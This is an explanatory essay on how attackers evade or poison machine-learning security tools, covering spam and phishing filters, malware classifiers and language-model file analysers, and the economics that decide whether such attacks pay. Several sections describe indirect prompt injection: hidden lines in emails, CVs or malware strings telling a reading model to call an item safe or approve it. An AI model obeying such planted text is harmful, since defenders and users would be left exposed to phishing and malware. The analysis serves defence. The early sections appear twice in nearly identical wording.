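# Attacks on AI-Based Cybersecurity Systems: Attackers' Motives and the Incident Record

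## Learned security tools and how they can be manipulated

Security software sorts emails, files and network connections into harmful and harmless. For about twenty years, much of it has used machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them all. A *learned security tool* is security software whose verdicts come at least partly from a model trained on data. Examples include spam filters, phishing detectors (phishing is fraud by fake message or website) and malware classifiers (malware is software written to steal or do damage). Since 2023, some security teams have also used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read suspicious files and explain what they do. Criminals lose money when these tools work, so some try to make them err. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and its first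 papers, from 2004, dealt with spam filters.

### From an email to a verdict

When an email pretends to come from the recipient's bank and asks for a login through a link, a conventional filter first turns the message into features, which are measurable properties such as the words it contains or the domain the link leads to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) analyses SpamBayes, an old open-source filter that is a simple example of the whole process. In training, SpamBayes counts how often each word occurs in mail labelled as spam and in mail labelled as legitimate. From those counts it estimates how likely an email containing that word is to be spam. It then combines the estimates for the words in a new message into a single score, assuming that the words are independent of one another.

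The filter then compares the score with two thresholds. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. The bank email goes to the spam folder if it scores 0.95, is labeled "unsure" at 0.85, and lands in the inbox at 0.15. An attacker therefore only needs to get the score below a threshold, not make the email look truly innocent.

The defender chooses the threshold, and a stricter one catches more phishing but also discards more genuine emails from the bank. Attackers can benefit from either kind of error. A phisher wants the filter to miss a malicious message. But Huang and colleagues point out that a flood of false alarms can also help a spammer, because a user whose real mail keeps disappearing will probably switch the filter off.

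Commercial products combine several components. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a phishing detector that judges screenshots of web pages. Several image classifiers each do one job, such as identifying a logo's owner or finding a login form, and together they produce a confidence score. The system blocks or allows clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to human analysts, whose answers help to improve the models. In other products, items that match a known signature (a stored pattern from an earlier attack) are classified without reaching a model.

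The model is one component of a larger *detector*, the whole system that decides whether an item is malicious using models, rules, reputation lists and human review. Fooling the model does not necessarily fool the detector, and much confusion in this field comes from treating the two as the same.

### From a program to a verdict

A malware classifier can also examine a suspicious program, such as a free utility that an employee has downloaded to an Apple computer. In static analysis, the tool examines the file without running it, looking at its code, the system functions it calls and the text stored inside it. In dynamic analysis, the tool runs the program in a closed environment and watches what it does. Either way, the tool computes a score from the program's features and uses a threshold to reach a verdict, as with the email.

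Tools that use a language model differ in the middle of this path. VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines, began using one in early 2023 on small scripts and later extended it to documents, software packages and finally compiled programs. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes the procedure for Apple programs. A full translation of a program's code would often be too long for the model, so the pipeline first extracts the most informative pieces, including the points where execution starts, the outside functions the program uses, summaries of selected functions and relevant text strings. Google's Gemini model reads this digest in one pass and writes a short report for an analyst.

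On 18 October 2025, Quintero and colleagues ran the system on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time that day. The model judged 164 malicious, while at least one antivirus engine flagged 67. Manual analysis showed that one program no engine had flagged was a data stealer; eleven engines detected it ten days later. The model also helped expose 30 false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. Its own mistakes included calling a harmless component of a programming tool malicious, despite describing it accurately, because it could not see the setting in which the component normally runs. These are the operator's own results from a single day, and they do not include the number of malicious programs that the model passed as clean, which is the figure most useful to an attacker.

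### How far language models have spread

Learned security tools read files and also handle alerts. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* examines emails that employees have reported as phishing and gives a verdict, explaining its reasons in plain language. It can adjust its analysis of these alerts based on approved feedback from analysts. Teams also use AI to review software for flaws and hostile code.

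The best current figure for adoption covers AI of every kind and comes from *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the training organisation SANS Institute that collected 444 responses from people who work in security monitoring. It found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The rest used them ad hoc, often with no agreed way of checking the output. The closest figures for language models come from a second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), in which 56% of respondents reported using generative AI to analyse logs and 51% to explain threats. Use of AI in application security, the testing of software for weaknesses, rose from 37% to 67% in a year.

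I read Bromiley's percentages as upper estimates for the profession, because all 536 respondents came from organisations that already used AI or planned to, a security vendor sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for another vendor. About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past twelve months. Most of those errors presumably had no attacker behind them, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence of an attack.

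## Learned security tools and how they can be manipulated

Security software sorts emails, files and network connections into harmful and harmless. For about twenty years, much of it has used machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past examples instead of getting them all from an engineer. A *learned security tool* is security software whose verdicts come at least partly from a model trained on data. Familiar examples are spam filters, detectors of phishing (fraud by fake message or website) and classifiers of malware (software written to steal or do damage). Since 2023, some security teams have also used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read suspicious files and explain what they do. Criminals lose money when these tools work, so some try to make the tools err. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and some of its earliest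 papers, from 2004, dealt with spam filters.

### From an email to a verdict

When an email pretends to come from the recipient's bank and asks for a login through a link, a conventional filter first turns the message into features, which are measurable properties such as the words it contains or the domain the link leads to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) analyzes SpamBayes, an open-source filter that is old but simple enough to show the whole process. In training, SpamBayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then uses those counts to estimate how likely an email containing that word is to be spam. It scores a new message by combining the estimates for its words, assuming that the words are independent of one another.

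The filter then compares the score with two thresholds. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. If the bank email scores 0.95, it goes to the spam folder. At 0.85 the filter labels it "unsure", and at 0.15 it goes to the inbox. An attacker therefore only needs to lower the score past a threshold, not make the email look innocent in any deeper sense.

The defender chooses the filter's threshold, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. A stricter threshold catches more phishing but also discards more genuine email, such as messages from a bank. Attackers can benefit from either error. A phisher wants a miss, meaning a malicious item that passes. Huang and colleagues point out that many false alarms can also help a spammer, because a user whose real mail keeps disappearing will probably switch the filter off.

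Commercial products have more parts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a phishing detector that judges screenshots of web pages. Several image classifiers each do one job, such as identifying logos or finding login forms, and together they produce a confidence score. The system automatically blocks or allows clear cases and sends uncertain ones to human analysts, whose answers help improve the models. In some other products, items that match a known signature (a stored pattern from an earlier attack) are classified without ever reaching a model.

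The model is one component of a *detector*, the whole system of models, rules, reputation lists and human review that decides whether an item is malicious. The rest of the detector can still catch an attack that fools the model.

### From a program to a verdict

A malware classifier can examine a suspicious program, such as a free utility that an employee has downloaded to an Apple computer, in two ways. In static analysis, the tool examines the file's code, the system functions it calls and the text stored inside it, without running the program. In dynamic analysis, the tool runs the program in a closed environment and monitors its behavior. In both cases, the classifier uses the program's features to compute a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict, as with the email.

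A language model changes the middle of this path. VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines, began using one on small scripts in early 2023 and later extended it to documents, software packages and finally compiled programs. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes the procedure for Apple programs. A full translation of a program's code is often too long for the model, so the pipeline first extracts the most informative pieces, including the points where execution starts, the outside functions the program uses, summaries of selected functions and relevant text strings. Google's Gemini model reads this digest in one pass and writes a short report for an analyst.

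On 18 October 2025, Quintero and colleagues ran the system on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time that day. The model judged 164 malicious, while at least one antivirus engine flagged 67. Manual analysis showed that one program no engine had flagged was a data stealer, and ten days later eleven engines detected it. The model's analysis also helped expose 30 false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. The model made mistakes too. It accurately described a harmless component of a programming tool but called it malicious because it had no information about the setting in which the component normally runs. These are the operator's own results from a single day, and they do not include how many malicious programs the model passed as clean, which is the number an attacker would most like to know.

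### How far language models have spread

Language models also handle alerts. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* examines emails that employees have reported as phishing, gives a verdict, and explains it in plain language. It can also adjust its analysis of these alerts based on analysts' feedback, once someone approves that feedback. Other teams use AI to review software for flaws before release.

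The best current figure for adoption covers AI of every kind. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a vendor-sponsored survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring, conducted for the training organisation SANS Institute, found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The closest figures for generative AI come from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), in which 56% reported using it to analyse logs and 51% to explain threats. Use of AI in application security, the testing of software for weaknesses, rose from 37% to 67% in a year.

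Bromiley's percentages are probably too high for the profession at large. All 536 respondents came from organisations that already used AI or planned to, a security vendor sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for another vendor. About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had misdirected their team at least once in the previous twelve months. Most of those errors presumably did not involve an attacker, so a wrong verdict alone is weak evidence of an attack.

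### What an attacker has to control

*Evasion* means getting a malicious item judged harmless, or left unjudged, by any method. The attacker needs control of the item. The sender of the bank email might misspell words that filters associate with fraud, pad the message with words typical of ordinary mail, or move the text into a picture. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field by Biggio and Roli, recounts how putting text in pictures spread in 2006 and 2007, how filters responded by extracting the text, and how spammers then added noise to the images to defeat the extraction.

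An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often by an optimisation algorithm, so that a model misjudges it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines evasion in terms of such inputs. A wider definition suits security better, because a criminal who blurs the logo on a fake login page to get it past a detector has evaded that detector without using an algorithm.

An attacker never fully controls the item that a security tool examines. A spammer writes an email's content but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and cannot control the information that mail servers add on the way. The attacker's changes must also leave the email able to persuade its reader, or the program able to do its damage. Code that never executes may mislead a static classifier, but it makes no difference to a tool that monitors the program as it runs.

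*Poisoning* corrupts the data or feedback a model learns from, so the attacker must influence training, usually before sending the email meant to evade detection. Anyone can get messages into a spam filter's training data by emailing its users, but getting them labeled as the attacker wants is harder. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people who filter their own mail would rarely mark an obvious phishing email as legitimate but would readily mark strange junk as spam. They therefore designed attack emails full of ordinary words. Once users label these emails as spam and the filter retrains, it treats everyday words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Public webmail is easier to poison because attackers can open accounts and report their own spam as "not spam".

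*Feedback abuse* uses the same reporting button to submit false reports meant to make a system punish innocent people or content. A shop owner might hire people to report a rival's newsletters as spam until the mail service blocks them. Drawing on Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) lists revenge, removing competitors and covering tracks among the motives in *Attacks against machine learning*. False complaints can be enough even if the model learns nothing false, because a rule may penalise senders after a certain number of complaints. Bursztein advised never letting reports trigger a penalty directly. If the same reports are also used in the next round of training, one campaign can be both feedback abuse and poisoning.

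*Prompt injection* is text placed in material that a language model will read, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs and an applicant who hides a line telling the model to approve theirs. This is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and relies on someone else to feed it the text. In an email, the attacker needs to control only some of the text, which can include text the recipient never sees. The sender of the bank email, for example, could hide a note telling any model that checks the message to call it safe.

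Language models are open to manipulation because they receive the defender's instructions and the suspicious email as one run of text and predict what comes next. They have no built-in boundary between instructions and evidence. Developers can mark off the untrusted text or train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, and David C expects such measures to lower the risk without removing it.

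Malware can also carry hidden text. Malware authors choose the text strings inside their files, and VirusTotal's pipeline passes strings to Gemini along with other data. The security company ESET describes a malicious script with a comment (a note that the computer skips when it runs the code) that seems intended only to trigger the safety rules of a model reading the file. *AI-analysis evasion* is the term for text planted in malware to mislead or stop a language model that analyses it.

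### What attackers know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and could calculate which change to the bank email lowers its score most. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to test a tool against the worst case. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has only partial knowledge and might know, for example, that the filter counts words but not which emails it learned from. The attacker could then collect similar emails, train a substitute filter and look for changes that fool it, since those changes might also fool the real one.

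A black-box attacker can at most submit items and see the response. Biggio and Roli object to calling this "zero" knowledge, because anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it learned from spam and ordinary mail, and has to guess what kind of features it uses, or changes to a message will have no effect. Huang and colleagues went further and advised designers to assume, as cipher designers do, that attackers know the algorithm. This was true of SpamBayes, whose code was public.

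In practice most attackers cannot see the score. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible when the people subject to it may not know whether, when or why it acted. In their study, the creator of a phishing page could test the commercial detector only by subscribing to the product, opening the page and waiting to see whether it reached a blocklist. A spammer blocked by Facebook typically cannot tell which of its four layers of defence was responsible. This lack of feedback is partly deliberate. Bursztein recommended giving attackers as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and never returning confidence values.

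Malware authors have an easier task, because they can test a file against antivirus products before releasing it. Language models may give attackers a further advantage. An outsider cannot see the instructions VirusTotal gives Gemini, but can experiment with Gemini. Crowley found that 38% of respondents used AI products as the vendor supplied them, which suggests that planted text tuned against one copy of a product could work at many sites.

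### What counts as an attack, and as proof

An attack belongs to this subject only if it targets the defender's model or the detector around it. That excludes a criminal who asks a chatbot to write the bank email, who is using AI rather than attacking it, and the job applicant with the hidden line, who is attacking a model that has no security function. Tools that switch protection off are a borderline case. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches a computer for signs of attack and can block them, and an *EDR killer* disables endpoint protection instead of deceiving it. The malware still goes unjudged, so this counts as evasion. It matters here because an attacker who can turn protection off has less reason to deceive it.

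Reports of attacks vary widely in how much they prove, so it helps to distinguish attempts, effects and harm. An *attempt* means that someone tried to manipulate the tool. An *effect* means that the tool's verdict changed. *Harm* means that a victim suffered as a result. In the bank email, hidden text addressed to a model establishes an attempt. There is an effect if the filter passes the email but would have stopped it without that text. There is harm if the recipient then enters a password and suffers a loss because of it.

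A malware sample from 2025 shows why the levels matter. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes it as apparently the first documented malware built to persuade an AI system that it is harmless. According to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*, Check Point's system flagged the file as malicious and noted the planted text. The sample is good evidence of an attempt, but the attempt failed against that system.

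It is also a mistake to infer from a missed detection that an attacker tried to manipulate the tool. Every antivirus engine on VirusTotal passed the data stealer of 18 October on its first day, but new malware often gets through simply because it is unlike anything the engines have processed before. Proving that manipulation had an effect requires a comparison, ideally of the same file with and without the manipulation, and few public reports include one.

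The other distinction is between an *incident*, in which a real attacker has a malicious purpose, and a *demonstration*, in which researchers or testers carry out an attack without one. Demonstrations can establish an effect clearly because the testers control the conditions and can repeat the comparison, but they do not show whether criminals would use the attack. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a file with hidden text on a public scanning service may come from a gang or from a student trying out an idea, and the file alone is often not enough to tell which.

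## Why attackers do it, and when it pays

Manipulating a security tool that uses machine learning takes time and often money. Most attackers do it to make the tool miss malicious activity, though some want to trigger false alarms. An attacker's motive determines which kind of error is useful, how many errors they need and how much each one is worth.

### What an attacker gains from an error

Spammers and phishers want many messages to get past the detector, because almost nobody responds to any one message. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that most people do not buy fake sunglasses, so a professional spammer has to post constantly to earn anything. Posting that often makes spammers easier to detect, since ordinary users do not behave that way. A spammer could post rarely and carefully imitate a normal user, but the work would cost more than a few posts can earn.

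Free use of a platform is a similar motive, and attackers who want it benefit when the detection system misses their accounts. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Bursztein and his colleagues at Google saw a surge of people trying to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers without paying. They abused the free tier, paid with stolen credit cards and hijacked customers' accounts. Mining there normally loses money for anyone who pays the bill, so the attack made sense only when the computing was free and coin prices were high.

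Ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, also want the detector to miss their malware, but one miss may be enough because the malware has to go unnoticed only until it has done its damage. Spies have a harder task, because their access is valuable only while it lasts and every later scan is another chance of discovery. Discovery may also expose their tools and the other places where they are using them. Spies can justify far more work per target than spammers can, but even those with a government behind them have budgets, as Apruzzese and colleagues note.

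An attacker can hurt a competitor or an enemy by causing a false alarm in a defender's system, so that a mail service blocks a rival's newsletter or a platform suspends an opponent's account. Bursztein found a black-market post on how to "use Google" against a competitor. The motive need not be financial. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push the CNN app down the app stores' rankings. Those rankings are not security tools, but they are open to the same abuse. Attackers have also inflated the popularity of innocent people's content, either to get those people punished or to hide which accounts were paying for the fake activity.

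For attackers who are curious or want a reputation, evading detection is itself the reward. Herley (2014) observes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attacker who only wants acknowledgement is finished once he gets in, and a few screenshots are enough proof. Such attackers may spend weeks on an elaborate trick that no criminal would find worthwhile. If they publish it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

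### The price of getting past a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early formal account of these choices, treats spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from correct verdicts, loses from errors and bears a cost for measuring each feature of a message. The spammer gains when a spam message passes as legitimate and bears a cost for each feature changed. That cost can take the form of lost sales, as when a product name is misspelt. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through.

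Their filter is a word-counting one, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a total score. The *gap* is the distance between a message's score and the threshold. The spammer has to choose changes that together reduce the score by at least *gap*, at the lowest total cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake bank email scores 3 points over a spam filter's threshold. Misspelling the bank's name removes 2 points and costs the spammer 3 cents in lost victims. Padding the text with everyday words removes 1 point and costs 1 cent, and moving all the text into a picture removes 3 points and costs 5 cents. The cheapest way past the filter is to misspell and pad, for 4 cents. If a delivered email brings in 5 cents on average, the spammer disguises it. If it brings in 3 cents, the spammer doesn't, even though the disguise would work.

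Dalvi and colleagues also prove a shortcut for identifying emails that a spammer won't disguise. Padding is the most efficient change in the example, lowering the score by one point for each cent spent. A spammer with 5 cents to gain therefore won't disguise an email that is more than 5 points over the threshold. A filter that can be fooled can still deter spammers if it scores their emails far enough above the threshold.

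They then built a filter designed to counter the spammer's best disguise, and it did far better on spam data than an ordinary filter. But the game assumes that both players know each other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter completely, which they conceded was unlikely in practice. The game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, was also too hard to compute in general, so they mostly studied one move by each side.

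In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that passes and one that the filter blocks, and learns the rest by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. The attacker looks for a passing message as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch, without working out the whole filter. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that an attacker who counts every changed word equally can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem.

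They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the typical successful attack on one filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 test messages. The other filter needed 12 changes and about 10,000 tests. More than half of the successful attacks changed at most 17% more words than the true minimum. In 16% of the runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, the attack could not begin because swapping words in the body of the message did not reveal a feature that mattered.

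Those filters are twenty years old and far simpler than today's layered detectors, so the counts don't carry over to current systems. They do show that learning about a filter takes effort, and that the defender can increase the effort required. If a mail service let each account send 100 test messages a day (an invented limit), 25,000 tests would take 250 account-days. When services imposed such limits, Bursztein reports, attackers bought accounts and internet addresses, and a busy black market grew up to sell them. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today will still be useful after the filter retrains. Most later work has not measured costs any better. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning security from leading conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% did not mention economics at all, and that those that tried to measure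 cost often left out human time and expertise.

### Many victims or a few

The cost of a disguise also depends on how many times the attacker can use it. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why only a small fraction of internet users seem to come to harm each year when most neglect basic precautions. His explanation depends on how an attack's cost grows with the number of people it reaches. Reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more in a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, but doubles the cost of a targeted attack, because each victim takes separate work. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports that Herley said, at the workshop where he presented the paper, that with a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible".

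A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so the victims must be worth much more than average. That works only if wealth, or whatever else the attacker is after, is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated enough, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2% of Americans had above-average wealth, but those people are hard to find. In an example from Herley's later paper, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everybody else.

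The same division applies to manipulating a detector. Hidden text that goes into every copy of an email is scalable, while a disguise fitted to one company's particular detector is not, and makes sense only if that company is a rich target. But a disguise fitted to a widely sold product takes the same effort to make whether the attacker uses it once or everywhere.

Getting past the detector is also only one step in stealing money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they find them, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a money mule, someone who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this business. A gang short of mules gains nothing by getting more phishing past the filter. His evidence on income is consistent with this conclusion.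 A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

These figures are old, and one part of the argument is out of date. Herley classed phishing that uses facts about the victim as targeted because a person had to write each message. Language models now write such messages for almost nothing, so much of that work has probably become scalable, though recruiting money mules still takes people.

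### Why attackers keep old methods

An attacker who has a working method often does best to keep using it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) builds a theory on that idea and tests it on software flaws. An attacker pays a large fixed cost to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, and then very little to maintain it. If *N* is the number of machines and *θ* the share that have the flaw, then *N*·*θ*·e^(−λt) machines are still open to attack after time *t*, where *λ* is the rate at which owners fix their machines. The attacker's income falls along the same curve. The attacker writes a new exploit only when the extra income justifies paying the fixed cost again.

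The data came from Symantec, an antivirus company, and covered more than a million computers for up to three years each, ending in or before 2013. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Mass attackers also tended to use a single exploit for each version of a program. The clearest exception was a pair of exploits for Internet Explorer 7, but the code for one was a rearranged copy of the other, so the fixed cost of making the copy was close to zero.

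The data do not identify who launched each attack, and the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues consider two other explanations, that few people have the skill to write exploits and that criminals struggle to find suppliers. They think the busy underground market is evidence against the first.

Allodi and colleagues' model counts disguising malware from antivirus software as part of an attacker's small running cost. They treat this cost as negligible because criminals can automate the disguise in minutes with packing, which compresses or scrambles a program so that its file looks new. They add that they would have to revise the model if defenders widely deployed detection that recognised every variant of an attack. In their account, evasion in the early 2010s was quick and routine, and a learned detector that changed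 this would also change how attackers spend their time.

### When an attack is worth mounting

A single inequality holds most of these considerations. An attack on a security tool is worth mounting if

*k* · *N* · *v* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*

Here *k* is the number of campaigns the attacker can run before the defender adapts, *N* is the number of items in each campaign, and *v* is the average value of the items that get through, counting those that recipients ignore. The share of items that pass is *p*₀ without the attack and *p*₁ with it. The attack's total cost, including testing and labor, is *c*. An attacker who wants false alarms can use the same inequality, with *p* as the share of innocent items that the tool blocks and *v* as the value of blocking one.

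In a hypothetical example, a phisher sends 100,000 emails per campaign, earns 5 cents per delivered email, and faces a filter that lets 10% through. Adding a sentence meant to mislead the filter costs $1 and raises the share that passes to 15%, which adds $250 in revenue per campaign (100,000 × $0.05 × 0.05). A tailored attack costs $5,000 to develop and raises the share to 60%, which adds $2,500 per campaign.

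| Campaigns before the defender adapts | Profit from the planted sentence | Profit from the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $249 | −$2,500 |
| 2 | $499 | $0 |
| 3 | $749 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $2,499 | $20,000 |

The tailored attack pays only if *k*, the number of campaigns it survives, is more than two, and from the third campaign onwards it is also the better choice. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 exchange on Twitter that calculating an adversarial example costs little compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no shared feature for defenders to detect. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale. If the block came a tenth of the way through the first campaign, the tailored attack in the example would earn $250 and cost $5,000.

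Battista Biggio, one of the founders of the research field, replied that the changes involved were ordinary ones that legitimate programs also contain, and that showing the weakness helps raise the bar. Apruzzese and colleagues, who reproduce the exchange, think both sides had a point but were talking about different attackers. Berlin had in mind someone sending thousands of files, while much of the research is about someone sending a few. Their explanation seems right. Someone who attacks a single company has no later campaign to protect. Suppose one delivered file is worth $200,000 on average to a ransomware gang, and a $5,000 disguise raises a file's chance of passing from 50% to 60%. The expected gain is $20,000, which exceeds the cost of the disguise on the first attempt.

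The baseline *p*₀ matters as much, and it is easy to set too low. It should be the share that passes with the best cheap method the attacker already has. If ordinary packing or a blurred logo gets 55% through, the $5,000 attack adds only 5 percentage points and earns an extra $250 per campaign, so it needs more than 20 campaigns to make a profit. The answer to Berlin's other question, why anyone would prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get through, depends mainly on this baseline.

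Costs that rise with volume are a separate limit on profit. In the phishing example, the tailored attack is worth 2.5 cents per email (5 cents times 50 points). If each email needed even 3 cents of individual work, the attack would lose money however many campaigns the attacker ran.

For a spy, the calculation also includes the loss *L* from being discovered. The expected return from an item is then *p*·*v* − (1 − *p*)·*L*, and raising the chance of passing from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is worth (*p*₁ − *p*₀)·(*v* + *L*). This potential loss makes careful evasion more valuable to a spy than to a thief who loses little when a file is blocked.

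Apruzzese and colleagues offer a coarser tool, a grid for defenders who lack such numbers. An attack with high benefit and low cost to the attacker is "very likely", one with low benefit and high cost is "unlikely", and the two mixed cases are "likely". The defender combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure. The countermeasure is worth adopting if the risk is high and its cost is low, not worth adopting if the risk is low and its cost is high, and may be worth adopting otherwise.

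The grid is good for ruling out attacks that nobody would bother with, but it cannot separate the two options in the phishing example. A planted sentence with a small benefit and a tailored attack with a large cost are both rated "likely", while the inequality predicts many planted sentences and only an occasional tailored attack.

### Four predictions

If attackers reason roughly in this way, the record of real attacks should show four things.

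1. Attackers use the cheapest method that beats the whole detector. A disguise that fools the model is worthless if a reputation list then blocks the email, because *p*₁ stays equal to *p*₀. Optimisation algorithms should be rare among criminals wherever a blurred logo does the job, as in the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. Regular criminal use of expensive methods where cheap ones still work would count against this prediction.

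2. Attackers avoid or disable a tool when that costs less than deceiving it. They can choose victims who do not run it, use a channel it does not cover, or switch it off with an EDR killer. An attacker who already controls the computer has the last option ready to hand, and one EDR killer may work at many victims.

3. Attackers add tricks that are almost free even when the tricks rarely work. The $1 sentence covers its cost in a single campaign if it gets 20 extra emails through out of 100,000. The prediction fails if the trick makes detection more likely, since a strange sentence addressed to a machine is also something for a defender to search for. If it holds, finding a lot of planted text shows that planting is cheap, and says very little about whether it works.

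4. Attackers poison only where they control a feedback channel and profit repeatedly. They pay for poisoning before the model retrains and collect afterwards, so they need many later campaigns. They also share the benefit, because a filter that has learned to trust a certain kind of mail lets in rival spammers' mail too. A group that spends $5,000 on accounts that report its mail as "not spam", and so raises the share that passes from 10% to 20%, needs more than ten campaigns to profit. Feedback abuse is different, because one successful false report can be the whole prize.

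All four assume attackers who care about the return on their effort. Attackers driven by curiosity or ambition can break every one of them, so elaborate attacks should come mostly from researchers, contest entrants and people trying to prove themselves.

### What a defender should pay

The defender must also decide whether to make the model itself harder to fool, or "robust." Training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computing, according to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025). Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they don't use weak clues that are useful but easy to fake.

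Their model asks how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the fraction of all inputs that are attacks on the model (not the attacker's pass rates *p*₀ and *p*₁). An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. The two models then cost the defender the same when

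*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = (1 − *A* + *z*) · [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*]

The left side is the ordinary model's cost per input and the right side is the robust model's. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and solving for *z* gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

*z* = *c*ₐ·*p*·*A* / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ·*p*)

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to *z* = *A*·*p*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues give this example and conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

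It is worth deriving the general formula from their first equation, because the simplified second equation appears to be missing a *z*, both in the published paper and in Raff and colleagues' 2023 preprint. As printed, the second equation reduces to *A*·*p* = 1 when the costs are equal, which would require a perfect model that receives only attacks. Their text still draws the correct conclusion for equal costs, so the error matters only when the costs differ.

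Successful attacks and ordinary errors usually differ in cost. Raff and colleagues compare a loan approved by mistake, which the borrower may well repay, with one approved for a fraudster who has already moved the money abroad, and they accept that the second can cost orders of magnitude more. At the same 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, a successful attack that costs ten times as much as an ordinary error justifies losing about 8.7 points of accuracy, and one that costs 100 times as much justifies losing about 48.

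The last number is not a target, because users would switch off a filter long before it was wrong more than half the time. The cost of an ordinary error would also stop being constant before that point. The calculation does show that the case against robustness depends heavily on equal costs, a poor assumption in security, where one missed file can shut down a company.

The extra cost of training counts against the robust model. With equal error costs *c*, each input the robust model handles saves *c*·(*A*·*p* − *z*). If an error costs $1 and robustness lowers accuracy by 0.45 points, the saving is half a cent per input, so it takes 200 million inputs to recover an extra $1 million of training. A large mail service would handle that many quickly, but a single company's internal tool never would.

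The result also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a customer that pays a ransom after malware gets past the detector it bought. The detector's maker usually loses little, because its contract or insurance covers the failure, and it may even earn money by helping with the recovery. A vendor that weighs only its own losses will give up less accuracy for robustness than its customers would want.

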